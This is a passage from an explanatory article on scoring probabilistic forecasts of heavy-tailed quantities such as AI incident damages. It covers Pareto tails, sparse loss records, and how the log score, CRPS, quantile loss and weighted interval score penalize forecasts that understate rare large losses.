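# Scoring forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities such as AI incident damages

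## What makes AI incident damages hard to forecast?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. For example, a chatbot might invent a refund policy, a fraudster might use a deepfake to impersonate a colleague on a video call, or a driver-assistance system might miss a vehicle in its blind spot. Insurers, governments and the companies that build these systems want to forecast the cost of such incidents. Most incidents cost little, but a few may cost more than all the rest combined. Statisticians call quantities with this pattern heavy-tailed.

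People usually judge forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that gives each forecast a number based on the outcome. Scoring rules work well for daily temperatures because every day brings a new and fairly typical outcome. There is no such steady supply of typical outcomes for AI damages. Rare losses make up a large part of the total, so a forecaster can score well for ten years while ignoring them.

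### One incident, or a whole year

The thing to forecast is an amount of money, and it comes in two versions: the damage of a single incident, or the damage of all incidents in a year. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, connect the two with a standard model from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

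Here N is the number of incidents in the year, each Z is the loss from one incident, and X is the total loss. Incidents arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution. The expected total is the expected number of incidents times the mean loss per incident.

Losses from AI incidents are unlikely to be independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, notes that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. A defect at one provider could cause many losses in the same week.

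### Distributions, averages and tails

A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over possible amounts instead of one best guess, and there are several ways to write it. The cumulative distribution gives, for each amount x, the chance that the damage is x or less, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The exceedance probability is one minus this, the chance that the damage is above x. The density is the slope of the cumulative curve, so it is high where outcomes are concentrated, and the area under it between two amounts is the chance that the damage falls between them.

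A quantile is the amount that a given share of outcomes fall below. The median is the 50% quantile and the 99th percentile is the 99% quantile. The mean, or expected value, is the average over a very long run of incidents. If the largest loss on record turns out to be ten times larger than first thought, the median stays the same, but the mean can rise a lot.

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers very large amounts. In a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding an amount x falls roughly like x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, doubling the amount cuts the chance of exceeding it to about 44% of what it was. This holds at every size, so about 44% of the incidents above $1 million also exceed $2 million, and about 44% of those above $1 billion also exceed $2 billion. Thin tails fall much faster. Carpenter and colleagues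 mention the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, as a simple choice for the loss per incident. With a mean of $6 million, it puts the chance of a loss above $1 billion at less than 1 in 10⁷².

The tail index also determines whether the mean is finite. The mean can be calculated by adding up the contributions from tenfold bands of losses, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. At α = 1.2, each band adds about 63% as much as the band below it, so the sum is finite. At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, and below 1 each band adds more than the one below it, so in both cases the sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

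### The Pareto example

As an illustration, suppose that every incident costs at least $1 million and that the chance of a cost above x million dollars is x to the power −1.2. This is a Pareto distribution, and its numbers are invented rather than estimated from AI incidents. The second column below shows a Pareto distribution with a slightly heavier tail.

| Damage per incident | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 1.1 |
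|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.8 million | $1.9 million |
| 99th percentile | $46 million | $66 million |
| Mean | $6 million | $11 million |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | about 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of expected damage from losses above $1 billion | 25% | 50% |

If the tail index is 1.2, about 88% of incidents cost less than the mean, and the costliest 1 in 4,000 account for a quarter of the expected damage. Lowering the index to 1.1 nearly doubles the mean but barely changes the median.

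The yearly total has the same problem. Suppose 400 such incidents happen in an average year. The expected total is then $2.4 billion. In about nine years out of ten, no single incident exceeds $1 billion and the total averages $1.8 billion. In the other years it averages about $8 billion. An analyst whose five years of data include no incident above $1 billion would probably underestimate the expected total by a quarter and see no sign of the error in the data.

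More data improves estimates of mean damages only slowly. Suppose an analyst has exact records of 100 incidents and knows that the distribution is Pareto. The usual estimate of the tail index α has a standard error of about α divided by the square root of the number of records, so an estimate of 1.2 has a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.96 to 1.44. The mean is $3.3 million at the top of that interval and infinite at the bottom. Even with 400 exact records, the interval for the mean runs from about $4 million to $13 million. Real analysts have messier records and do not know the shape of the distribution in advance.

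### Wars, pandemics and cyberattacks

AI losses are new, so the first place to look is similar losses with a longer history, and these vary enormously in size. Trout and colleagues estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses. Their estimate is about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and about $20 trillion, more than a hundred times as much, for COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars.

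Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made a well-known case that wars and pandemics have power-law tails. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) groups a study of violent conflict, written with Pasquale Cirillo, with work on phenomena whose mean is apparently infinite, meaning that their apparent tail index is 1 or less. Taleb also classes pandemics as fat-tailed, a term he reserves for extremely thick tails and power laws. The true mean is finite, because a war or a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. But that limit is so far above any recorded death toll that it is almost undetectable in the historical data, and the average of past deaths is a poor guide to the true mean.

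Cyber losses are the closest analogue to AI losses, and many AI losses are cyber losses. *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, reports that an average of ten cyber losses a year over the past five years exceeded $120 million, the cover that large US companies typically buy. That gives one point on the exceedance curve, which is not enough to determine its slope. The slope matters to an insurer setting aside capital for billion-dollar losses. Ten losses a year above $120 million would imply about 0.8 a year above $1 billion if the tail index beyond $120 million were 1.2, but only one every seven years if it were 2.

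The comparison supports expecting a heavy tail for AI incidents, but not a specific value for the tail index. Wars, epidemics and data breaches have different causes and different maximum sizes, and there is no particular reason why AI losses should have the same index as any of them.

### AI losses on record in 2026

Existing records mostly count incidents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright claims led the list, while businesses that merely deploy AI barely appeared. These counts help show where harm occurs first, but forecasting damages also requires the amounts lost, and 713 incidents could add up to almost any total.

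Other counts have the same limit. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) summarises an Allianz report, which says that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logged 179 cases for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, added 148 entries between May and July 2026.

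MIT does grade severity, using a language model to rate the database's incidents from 1 to 5 across 13 categories of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies Lorenz zonoids, a statistical tool for measuring inequality, to 1,498 of these incidents and treats the levels only as a ranking, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unstated amount. For a heavy-tailed quantity, this discards the most important information, since a $50 million loss and a $50 billion loss could both be graded 5.

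Court records cover a different set of harms, so they cannot simply fill the gap. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with US federal court opinions on AI. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance make up about 15% of the incidents, while similar topics make up under 5% of the opinions.

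Dollar figures are scattered, and they mix single cases with yearly totals:

- The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 when a deepfake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong.
- Allianz is handling AI claims worth millions of euros, and thinks that a truck crash involving driver assistance, or a suit over misleading statements to investors about AI, could cost insurers about $100 million.
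- The FBI's figure for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025 is $893 million, spread over an unstated number of crimes.
- Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

That last payment exceeds the FBI's figure for a whole year of crime. It belongs in the data only if the definition of an AI incident covers how a company acquired its training material, and one such decision about scope can dominate the total. Forecasting is harder still because victims never report some losses and others can't be attributed to AI. Insurers have not helped much so far. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined insurers' filings, incident databases and lawsuit records and found that most insurers take no declared position on AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). Insurers then record AI claims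 under cyber or liability headings, so no separate loss history builds up.

No credible estimate of the tail index for AI incident losses exists as of December 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes data on both the frequency and severity of losses as missing. Modellers borrow data on other risks instead. For example, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its loss categories against 10,037 public cyber incidents. It uses known monetary losses only to see whether its severity scale is plausible, and it does not estimate how often AI agents would cause claims.

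The concern that AI incident damages are heavy-tailed rests more on reasoning than on data. Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents with an index of AI usage and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. The largest losses seem to be growing, from a refund that an airline's chatbot made up in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames false claims in Google's AI search for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They argue that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the worst cases. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists very large maximum losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

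Loss records also go out of date. Trout and colleagues expect loss models to lag behind systems whose abilities change within months. By the time 400 good records exist, most will describe products that are no longer on the market.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

Because of these difficulties, forecasting platforms usually ask about a threshold. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community put the chance at 1%, and the answer was no. People disagree about whether such questions suit risks of this kind. For damages, a threshold question omits how far the loss falls above or below the threshold.

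Two forecasters might agree with the Pareto example up to $1 billion and agree that 1 incident in 4,000 exceeds that amount. The first thinks the tail above $1 billion has an index of 1.1, so losses in it average $11 billion. The second thinks the index is 2, so they average $2 billion. Their expected damages per incident are $7.3 million and $5 million, but they give the same answer to "will this incident cost over $1 billion?" and earn the same score every time. The question also doesn't test their forecasts of losses below $1 billion, which make up three quarters of expected damage in the original example.

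Forecasts at a second threshold give some information about the shape of the distribution. In late 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If such events arrive at a steady rate, those two probabilities imply a tail index of about 0.2 when the dollar thresholds decide both questions, and about 0.5 when the death thresholds do. Either value implies an infinite mean. Probably few of the forecasters believe that, and neither question required them to check whether their answers implied it.

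## How do the log score, the CRPS and quantile loss reward an honest forecast?

A threshold question tests one point on the exceedance curve. Testing the whole curve requires a full distribution from each forecaster and a rule that scores it against one observed loss. Most people use the log score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) or quantile loss for this. Metaculus uses a form of the log score, and meteorologists mostly use the CRPS. In this section, lower scores are better, although some authors flip the sign.

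### Honest reports and exaggerated ones

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time and has to report a probability of heads, r. One simple rule charges the forecaster the probability that they gave to the side that did not come up, so heads costs 1 − r and tails costs r. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r = 0.7 − 0.4r

The average penalty falls as r rises, so a forecaster who wants the best score will report r = 1, claiming that the coin always lands heads. That report has an average penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

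The Brier score removes this temptation by penalizing the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (1 − r)² for heads and r² for tails. The expected penalty is (r − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at r = 0.7. The 0.21 comes from the coin's randomness, and no forecaster can avoid it. Forecasting heads with certainty (r = 1) adds 0.09 to the expected penalty.

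A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, traces the problem of rewarding honest forecasts to Brier's work in 1950 and credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

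*Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) proves a very broad version of a general recipe for proper rules. For a yes-or-no event, the recipe starts with any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends downwards. The curve's height at p is the expected penalty of an honest forecaster who believes p. The penalty for a report r comes from the tangent to the curve at r, and equals the tangent's height at 1 if the event happened, or at 0 if it didn't. For the Brier score, the curve is p(1 − p), and its tangent at 0.7 has height 0.09 at 1 and 0.49 at 0, which are (1 − 0.7)² and 0.7². A forecaster who believes p but reports r has an expected penalty equal to the height of r's tangent at p. Because the curve bends downwards, the tangent is never below it, so misreporting never lowers the expected penalty.

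Improper rules can favour overconfident forecasts. The 2005 report version of Gneiting and Raftery's article examines 16,015 forecasts of sea-level air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, and typical errors were about 1.55 times what their spread suggested. Gneiting and Raftery put a bell curve around the average of the runs, set its width to a multiple of the spread, and looked for the multiple with the best average score. The best multiple was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, so both rules widened the forecasts. Two improper rules instead made the forecasts far narrower, though they were already too narrow. The best multiple was 0.05 under a rule that rewards the density itself, much like the coin rule above. It was 0.02 under a rule that meteorologists had used to assess forecasts,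 which rewards the probability within one millibar of the outcome.

A small change to a proper scoring rule can also make it improper. The FluSight Challenge, a flu forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped the penalty under its log score at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) that the capped score is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an extreme outcome has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Without the cap, reporting that probability would bring a penalty of 11.5 if the outcome happened. With the cap, the forecaster can report zero, risk a penalty of only 10, and improve their expected score by moving the probability to other outcomes. In damage forecasts, this rewards assigning zero probability to rare, enormous losses.

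### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed outcome:

log score = −ln f(y)

Here f is the forecast density and y is the observed damage. A forecast that assigns y twice the density another does has a log score lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of y. Changing the unit from dollars to millions of dollars shifts every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores stay the same.

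To see that the rule is proper, suppose that the true density is g. The expected extra cost of reporting f instead of g is

∫ g(x) ln( g(x) / f(x) ) dx

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because ln t is never larger than t − 1. With t = f/g, this gives ∫ g ln(f/g) dx ≤ ∫ (f − g) dx = 1 − 1 = 0, so ∫ g ln(g/f) dx ≥ 0. The divergence is zero only when f and g agree, so the log score is strictly proper.

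In the Pareto example, where the true tail index is 1.2, a forecaster who reports an index of 2 loses 0.156 per incident on average. If the truth were 2 and the report 1.2, the loss would be 0.111. The divergence is asymmetric, and in this pair reporting too thin a tail causes the larger loss.

The differences between two forecasts' log scores, summed over many incidents, equal the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the whole record. After 100 incidents, the honest forecaster's expected lead is 15.6. A lead of that size means that the record was about 6 million times more probable under the honest forecast.

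The log score is also the only smooth proper rule, apart from rescaled versions of itself, that depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. The proof is short for a list of three or more possible outcomes. Suppose the penalty is a function s of the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on can move a little probability from one outcome to another, and honesty is optimal only if no such move lowers the expected penalty. That requires q₁ s′(q₁) = q₂ s′(q₂), and the same for every other pair and every possible set of beliefs. So q s′(q) must be constant, which means s is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of this proof for densities.

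### The CRPS

Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, objected that a rule like the log score depends only on the density at the value that occurred and ignores how much probability lay close by. They wanted a rule that took account of the whole distribution, and they published one in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976).

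Their starting point is a yes-or-no question: will the damage be x or less? A forecaster who has given a cumulative distribution F has already answered it, since the probability is F(x), and the Brier score can mark that answer. The trouble is the choice of x. If the forecaster knows the threshold in advance, only one point of the distribution matters. Matheson and Winkler's solution was to add up the scores over every threshold:

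CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx

1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Its graph steps up from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast curve and this step, added up over all amounts, so its units are money.

Propriety follows from the coin calculation. If the true cumulative distribution is G, the expected Brier score at threshold x is (F(x) − G(x))² plus G(x)(1 − G(x)). Adding up over all thresholds gives

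expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx

An honest forecaster's expected CRPS consists of only the first part, which is $4.29 million per incident in the Pareto example. Reporting a tail index of 2, whether dishonestly or by mistake, adds a penalty of ∫ (F − G)² dx, or $0.14 million, for a total of $4.42 million. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this penalty is the same if the truth and the report swap places.

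An equivalent formula is often easier to use:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so the score doesn't penalize honest uncertainty too heavily. Anyone with a simulation model can estimate both terms from a sample, without a formula for the distribution.

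When a forecaster names a single amount, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the distance between that amount and the outcome. In the Pareto example, if the loss turns out to be $2 million, the penalty is $4 million for a forecast of "$6 million", the true mean, and $0.42 million for the full Pareto forecast.

### Quantile loss

Sometimes a forecaster gives only a few quantiles. Suppose that an insurer must set aside money for a loss before knowing its size. Every dollar too many costs 10 cents in lost returns and every dollar too few costs 90 cents in emergency borrowing. If the insurer sets aside q and the loss is y, the cost is

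- 0.9 × (y − q) if the loss is above q
- 0.1 × (q − y) if the loss is below q

This is quantile loss at level 0.9. Adding one more dollar to q costs 10 cents if the loss falls below q and saves 90 cents if it falls above. The expected cost and saving are equal when the loss is nine times as likely to fall below q as above it, so the best q is the 90% quantile. At a general level τ, the penalty per dollar is τ for a forecast that is too low and 1 − τ for one that is too high, and the best q is the τ-quantile by the same argument. This is the newsvendor's problem of how many papers to order each morning, and Matheson and Winkler used it in that form.

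If the true quantile is q and the forecaster reports a lower amount r, the expected extra loss is again an area, the integral of τ − G(x) from r to q. In the Pareto example, the true 90% quantile is $6.8 million, but a forecaster who assumes a tail index of 2 reports $3.2 million. The average loss is $3.49 million for the true quantile and $3.69 million for the lower report.

### One total, added up in two orders

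The CRPS is also quantile loss added up over all quantile levels. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) builds every sensible score for a quantile from a set of small penalties, and these make the reason easiest to see.

On a grid of damage amounts x and quantile levels τ, the penalty at each point depends on whether the forecast's τ-quantile and the outcome are above x. If only the quantile is above x, the penalty is 1 − τ. If only the outcome is above x, the penalty is τ. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.

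At a fixed level, the penalty applies to every amount between the quantile and the outcome, so adding it up over all amounts gives the quantile loss at that level.

The penalties can instead be added up over the levels τ at a fixed amount x. If the outcome is at or below x, the penalty 1 − τ applies to every level above F(x), and the total is (1 − F(x))² / 2. If the outcome is above x, the penalty τ applies to every level up to F(x), and the total is F(x)² / 2. In both cases, the total is half the Brier score at x.

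The grand total can't depend on the order of adding, so

CRPS = 2 × ∫ (quantile loss at level τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

In practice, forecasters submit a finite number of quantiles, so the weighted interval score (WIS) doubles the quantile loss at each level in a fixed list and takes the average. Bracher and colleagues designed it to approximate the CRPS for forecasts in this format. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions, asked for 23 levels: 1%, 2.5%, every 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the WIS as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

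The weighted interval score (WIS) gets its name from a second way of writing it. A central 98% interval runs from the 1% quantile to the 99% quantile. Its interval score is its width plus 100 times how far the outcome falls outside it, where 100 is 2 divided by the 2% chance of a miss. In the Pareto example, the interval runs from about $1 million to about $46 million for a tail index of 1.2, and to about $10 million for an index of 2. If a $50 million loss occurs, the wide interval scores 404 and the narrow one 4,009. The WIS multiplies each interval's score by half its chance of a miss, here 0.01, and combines the results with the error of the median.

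### Two forecasts and two losses

The table shows the scores of two Pareto forecasts, with tail indices of 1.2 and 2, for losses of $2 million and $50 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the density in the log score is per million dollars.

| | $2 million loss, index 1.2 | $2 million loss, index 2 | $50 million loss, index 1.2 | $50 million loss, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.34 | 1.39 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
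| CRPS | 0.42 | 0.33 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| Quantile loss, level 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 38.9 | 42.2 |
| WIS, 23 levels | 0.43 | 0.30 | 40.9 | 46.8 |

Anyone can check the first two rows by hand. For a Pareto forecast with tail index α and a minimum of 1, the log score is (α + 1) ln y − ln α. The CRPS is

(y − 1) − 2(1 − y^(1−α)) / (α − 1) + 1 / (2α − 1)

For an outcome of $2 million, the heavier-tailed forecast gets a slightly better log score, because that score depends only on the density at the outcome, which is 0.26 for the heavier forecast and 0.25 for the thinner one. The thinner forecast gets the better (lower) CRPS, even though its median of $1.4 million is further from the outcome than the heavier forecast's $1.8 million, because it placed less probability above $2 million. The region below $2 million adds 0.15 to the heavier forecast's CRPS and 0.29 to the thinner one's, but the region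 above adds 0.27 and 0.04. The thinner forecast also does better on quantile loss at 0.9, by a larger ratio, because its 0.9 quantile overshot the outcome by $1.2 million and the heavier forecast's by $4.8 million.

At $50 million, the heavier-tailed forecast scores better under every rule. It gave the outcome about 14 times the density, so the gap in log score is large. Its CRPS is only 7% better, because both forecasts put nearly all their probability far below $50 million and are penalized for most of that distance. The WIS gap is almost twice the CRPS gap because the WIS levels include 97.5% and 99%, which gives the upper tail more weight than a true average over all levels would. For still larger losses, the log score gap keeps widening, by about 1.8 for every tenfold increase, while the CRPS gap levels off.

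Scores on single incidents can mislead. If the true index is 1.2, the correct forecast gets the better log score in only about 46% of incidents, the better CRPS in 38%, and the better quantile loss at 0.9 in 22%. It still scores better on average because its wins are much larger than its losses. Propriety guarantees a better score only on average, so someone who counts wins incident by incident would pick the wrong forecaster under all three rules.

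### Should near misses count?

Statisticians call the log score local because it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. The CRPS, quantile loss and the WIS are sensitive to distance, so they reward a forecaster for putting probability near the outcome. The rules usually rank forecasts similarly when the forecasts are good, but their rankings diverge when the outcome falls far into the tail of every forecast.

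Bracher and colleagues built an example with two forecasts of a count, such as the hospital beds needed on a given day. Forecast A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast B has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number is 190, far above both means. A has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. B has the better weighted interval score (WIS), 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. Lower is better for both scores. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under A and 128 under B.

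In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo argued for local rules on the grounds that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth. Atmospheric scientists had already argued for distance-sensitive scores. Robert Winkler, who co-invented the CRPS, thought that local rules suit inference and distance-sensitive rules suit many decisions.

A distance-sensitive score suits damage forecasts because an insurer that reserved $40 million for a $50 million loss is far better off than one that reserved $4 million. But the log score needs fewer observations to tell whether the tail index is 1.2 or 2. Bracher and colleagues add that the log score's harshness may be appropriate if a single badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences.

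All proper scoring rules rank the true distribution first, so their reward for honesty is not a reason to choose one over another. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and every forecast of AI damages will be imperfect.

### What each rule needs from the distribution

The log score needs a density, which is a problem when outcomes pile up on exact values. Many incidents cost nothing, so an honest forecast puts some probability on exactly zero, where it has no density. Settlements may also tend to land on round figures like $1.5 billion. A forecaster can then put 1% of the probability on an interval one dollar wide around that figure. The density there is 10,000 per million dollars, and if the settlement lands on it the log score is −9.2, better than any smooth forecast could get. Gneiting and Raftery report that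 this happened in a 2005 machine learning contest, where the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially high densities on the values that the target could take. Scores that use the cumulative distribution avoid the problem, and so does asking for probabilities of ranges.

The CRPS does not need a density, but it is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean. The honest forecaster's expected score is ∫ G(1 − G) dx, and far out in a heavy tail the integrand shrinks like x to the power −α, so the integral is finite only if α is above 1. Quantile loss in its usual form has the same limit, because an outcome with an infinite mean is, on average, infinitely far from any quantile. But quantiles always exist, and Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, note that other loss functions can elicit them for every distribution.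 One way is to apply an increasing function with an upper limit to both the quantile and the outcome before comparing them.

For infinite means there is also the energy score, which replaces the distances in the CRPS with a power of them:

energy score = E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β

The energy score has a power β between 0 and 2, and β = 1 gives the CRPS. The score is strictly proper among distributions for which the average of |X|^β is finite, so for a heavy tail β has to be smaller than the tail index. With an index of 0.8 the mean is infinite, but the average square root of the damage is finite, so β = 0.5 works. A smaller β gives large losses less weight. With β = 0.5, making every amount 100 times larger makes the score only 10 times larger. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) uses the energy score in this way to study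 insurance claims with power-law tails.

The unmodified CRPS can often still compare forecasters when the mean is infinite. The expected difference in score between a wrong forecast and an honest one is ∫ (F − G)² dx. In the tail, the integrand shrinks at least as fast as x to the power −2α, where α is the smaller of the two tail indices, so the integral is finite whenever α is above one half. Suppose the true index is 0.8 and a rival reports 1.2. Both forecasters have an infinite expected CRPS, but the honest forecaster's expected score is better by $0.38 million per incident. The practical rule is to score both forecasters on the same incidents and average the differences, since neither forecaster's own average converges. This also works for quantile loss at any tail index, because the losses for two reports of a quantile never differ by more than the distance between the reports.

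If a forecast has a tail index of one half or less, its CRPS is infinite whatever the outcome. The Metaculus forecasts of AI disasters implied an index as low as 0.2. A forecaster who extended that tail without an upper limit would get an infinite CRPS even for a $2 million loss. An energy score would need a power below 0.2 to stay finite.

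## How much does a forecaster lose by leaving out the tail?

Most scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for leaving out the largest losses, whereas a tail that is far too heavy can make the CRPS infinite. Leaving out the largest losses is also the easier mistake to make, because most records contain none of them.

Suppose a forecaster agrees with the Pareto example on every amount below $1 billion but treats every larger loss as exactly $1 billion, perhaps because their software stops there or the largest loss on file was about that size. About 1 incident in 4,000 exceeds this cap, yet the cap lowers the expected damage from $6 million to $4.74 million per incident. An insurer who charged premiums on this basis for 400 incidents a year would collect about $500 million a year too little.

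### What each rule charges

The capped and honest forecasters report the same quantiles up to the 99.97% level, so their quantile losses are equal at those levels. The weighted interval score with 23 levels stops at 99%, so it gives them equal scores on every incident, including a $50 billion one. At the 99.99% level, the true quantile is $2.15 billion. The capped forecaster reports $1 billion, which raises their average quantile loss by $63,000, or about 5%.

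The expected CRPS does rise, by the squared gap between the two curves above $1 billion:

∫ (x^(−1.2))² dx from 1,000 to infinity = 0.000045

This is in millions of dollars, so the capped forecaster's CRPS is on average $45 worse per incident than the honest forecaster's $4.29 million, a difference of about one part in 95,000. The capped forecaster scores $45 better on every incident below $1 billion, because they put no probability above that amount. On the 1 incident in 4,000 that exceeds it, they score about $360,000 worse on average. Even for a $10 billion loss, their CRPS is only $0.93 million worse than the honest forecaster's, and both are about $9,990 million.

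The log score penalizes the capped forecaster much more heavily than the CRPS does, but only once a loss exceeds $1 billion. Below that amount the two densities are the same, so the scores are tied. The capped forecaster gave no density to larger amounts, so the first such loss brings an infinite penalty. That loss arrives after about 4,000 incidents on average, or ten years at 400 incidents a year. A contest of 1,000 incidents has a 78% chance of ending without one, in which case the log score produces a tie and the capped forecaster wins under the CRPS.

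Statisticians disagree about whether an infinite penalty is reasonable. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) describe both positions in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. Selten objected in 1998 that forecasters find very small probabilities hard to assign and may pick them arbitrarily to avoid the penalty. Benedetti argued in 2010 that the threat of an infinite penalty makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, however unlikely.

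The capped forecaster illustrates Selten's point. Suppose they give losses above $1 billion a total chance of 1 in 4 million, spread in the right proportions. The average penalty is then 0.0015 per incident. With a chance of 1 in 4 billion, it is 0.0032. No evidence could help them choose between those two chances, but choosing the smaller one more than doubles the penalty.

A maximum penalty of 10, like the one in the FluSight Challenge, would give both forecasters the same score on every loss above $1 billion. The honest forecaster would also reach the maximum, because their log score at $1 billion is already 15.0, with density measured per million dollars.

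A more realistic forecaster might accept that larger losses are possible but think they become rare quickly. Suppose this forecaster assigns the right probability to damage above $1 billion but uses a tail index of 3 beyond that amount. Their forecast has an expected damage of $4.87 million, and their expected log score is only about 0.00015 worse per incident than the honest forecaster's.

The table adds a forecaster who uses a tail index of 1.19 for all amounts. The last three columns show how much worse each expected score is than the honest forecaster's.

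| Forecast | Expected damage | CRPS | Quantile loss, level 0.9 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, index 1.2 | $6.00 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Index 1.19 throughout | $6.26 million | $74 | $107 | 0.000035 |
| Index 3 above $1 billion | $4.87 million | $18 | 0 | 0.00015 |
| Capped at $1 billion | $4.74 million | $45 | 0 | infinite |

The forecaster with index 1.19 overestimates the expected damage by only 4%, but has the worst CRPS and quantile loss of the four. The other two wrong forecasters underestimate the expected damage by about 20% and score better under both rules. The log score ranks the three wrong forecasters more sensibly.

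### Why the penalty is so small

Expected damage is the area under the exceedance curve, so a forecaster whose exceedance probability is too low by δ over a range of L dollars understates expected damage by δ × L. The CRPS squares the gap in probability before adding it up over the range, so the same error raises the expected CRPS by δ² × L, or δ dollars for each dollar of expected damage left out.

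In the middle of the distribution, δ can be 0.1, so each dollar of expected damage left out adds ten cents to the penalty. At the $1 billion cap, δ is 1/4,000, and it is smaller above the cap. In total, the capped forecaster leaves out $1.26 million of expected damage per incident and receives a penalty of $45, or $1 for every $28,000 left out.

If a forecast is wrong only above $1 billion, its expected penalty under the log score is the probability that damage exceeds $1 billion times the average penalty when it does. For the forecaster with index 3, that is 1/4,000 × 0.58, or 0.00015. This penalty is proportional to the tail's probability, not to its square, and so is the error in expected damage. But the error in expected damage also depends on how large the losses are, which does not affect the log score. The log score, too, therefore gives a smaller penalty per missing dollar as the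 error moves further out.

In the next table, the error starts at other amounts. The middle columns are for a forecaster who caps losses at the amount shown, and the last column is for one who uses an index of 3 above that amount.

| Error starts at | Incidents above it | Expected damage missed by the cap | CRPS penalty for the cap | Log score penalty for index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 16 | 53% | $28,400 | 0.037 |
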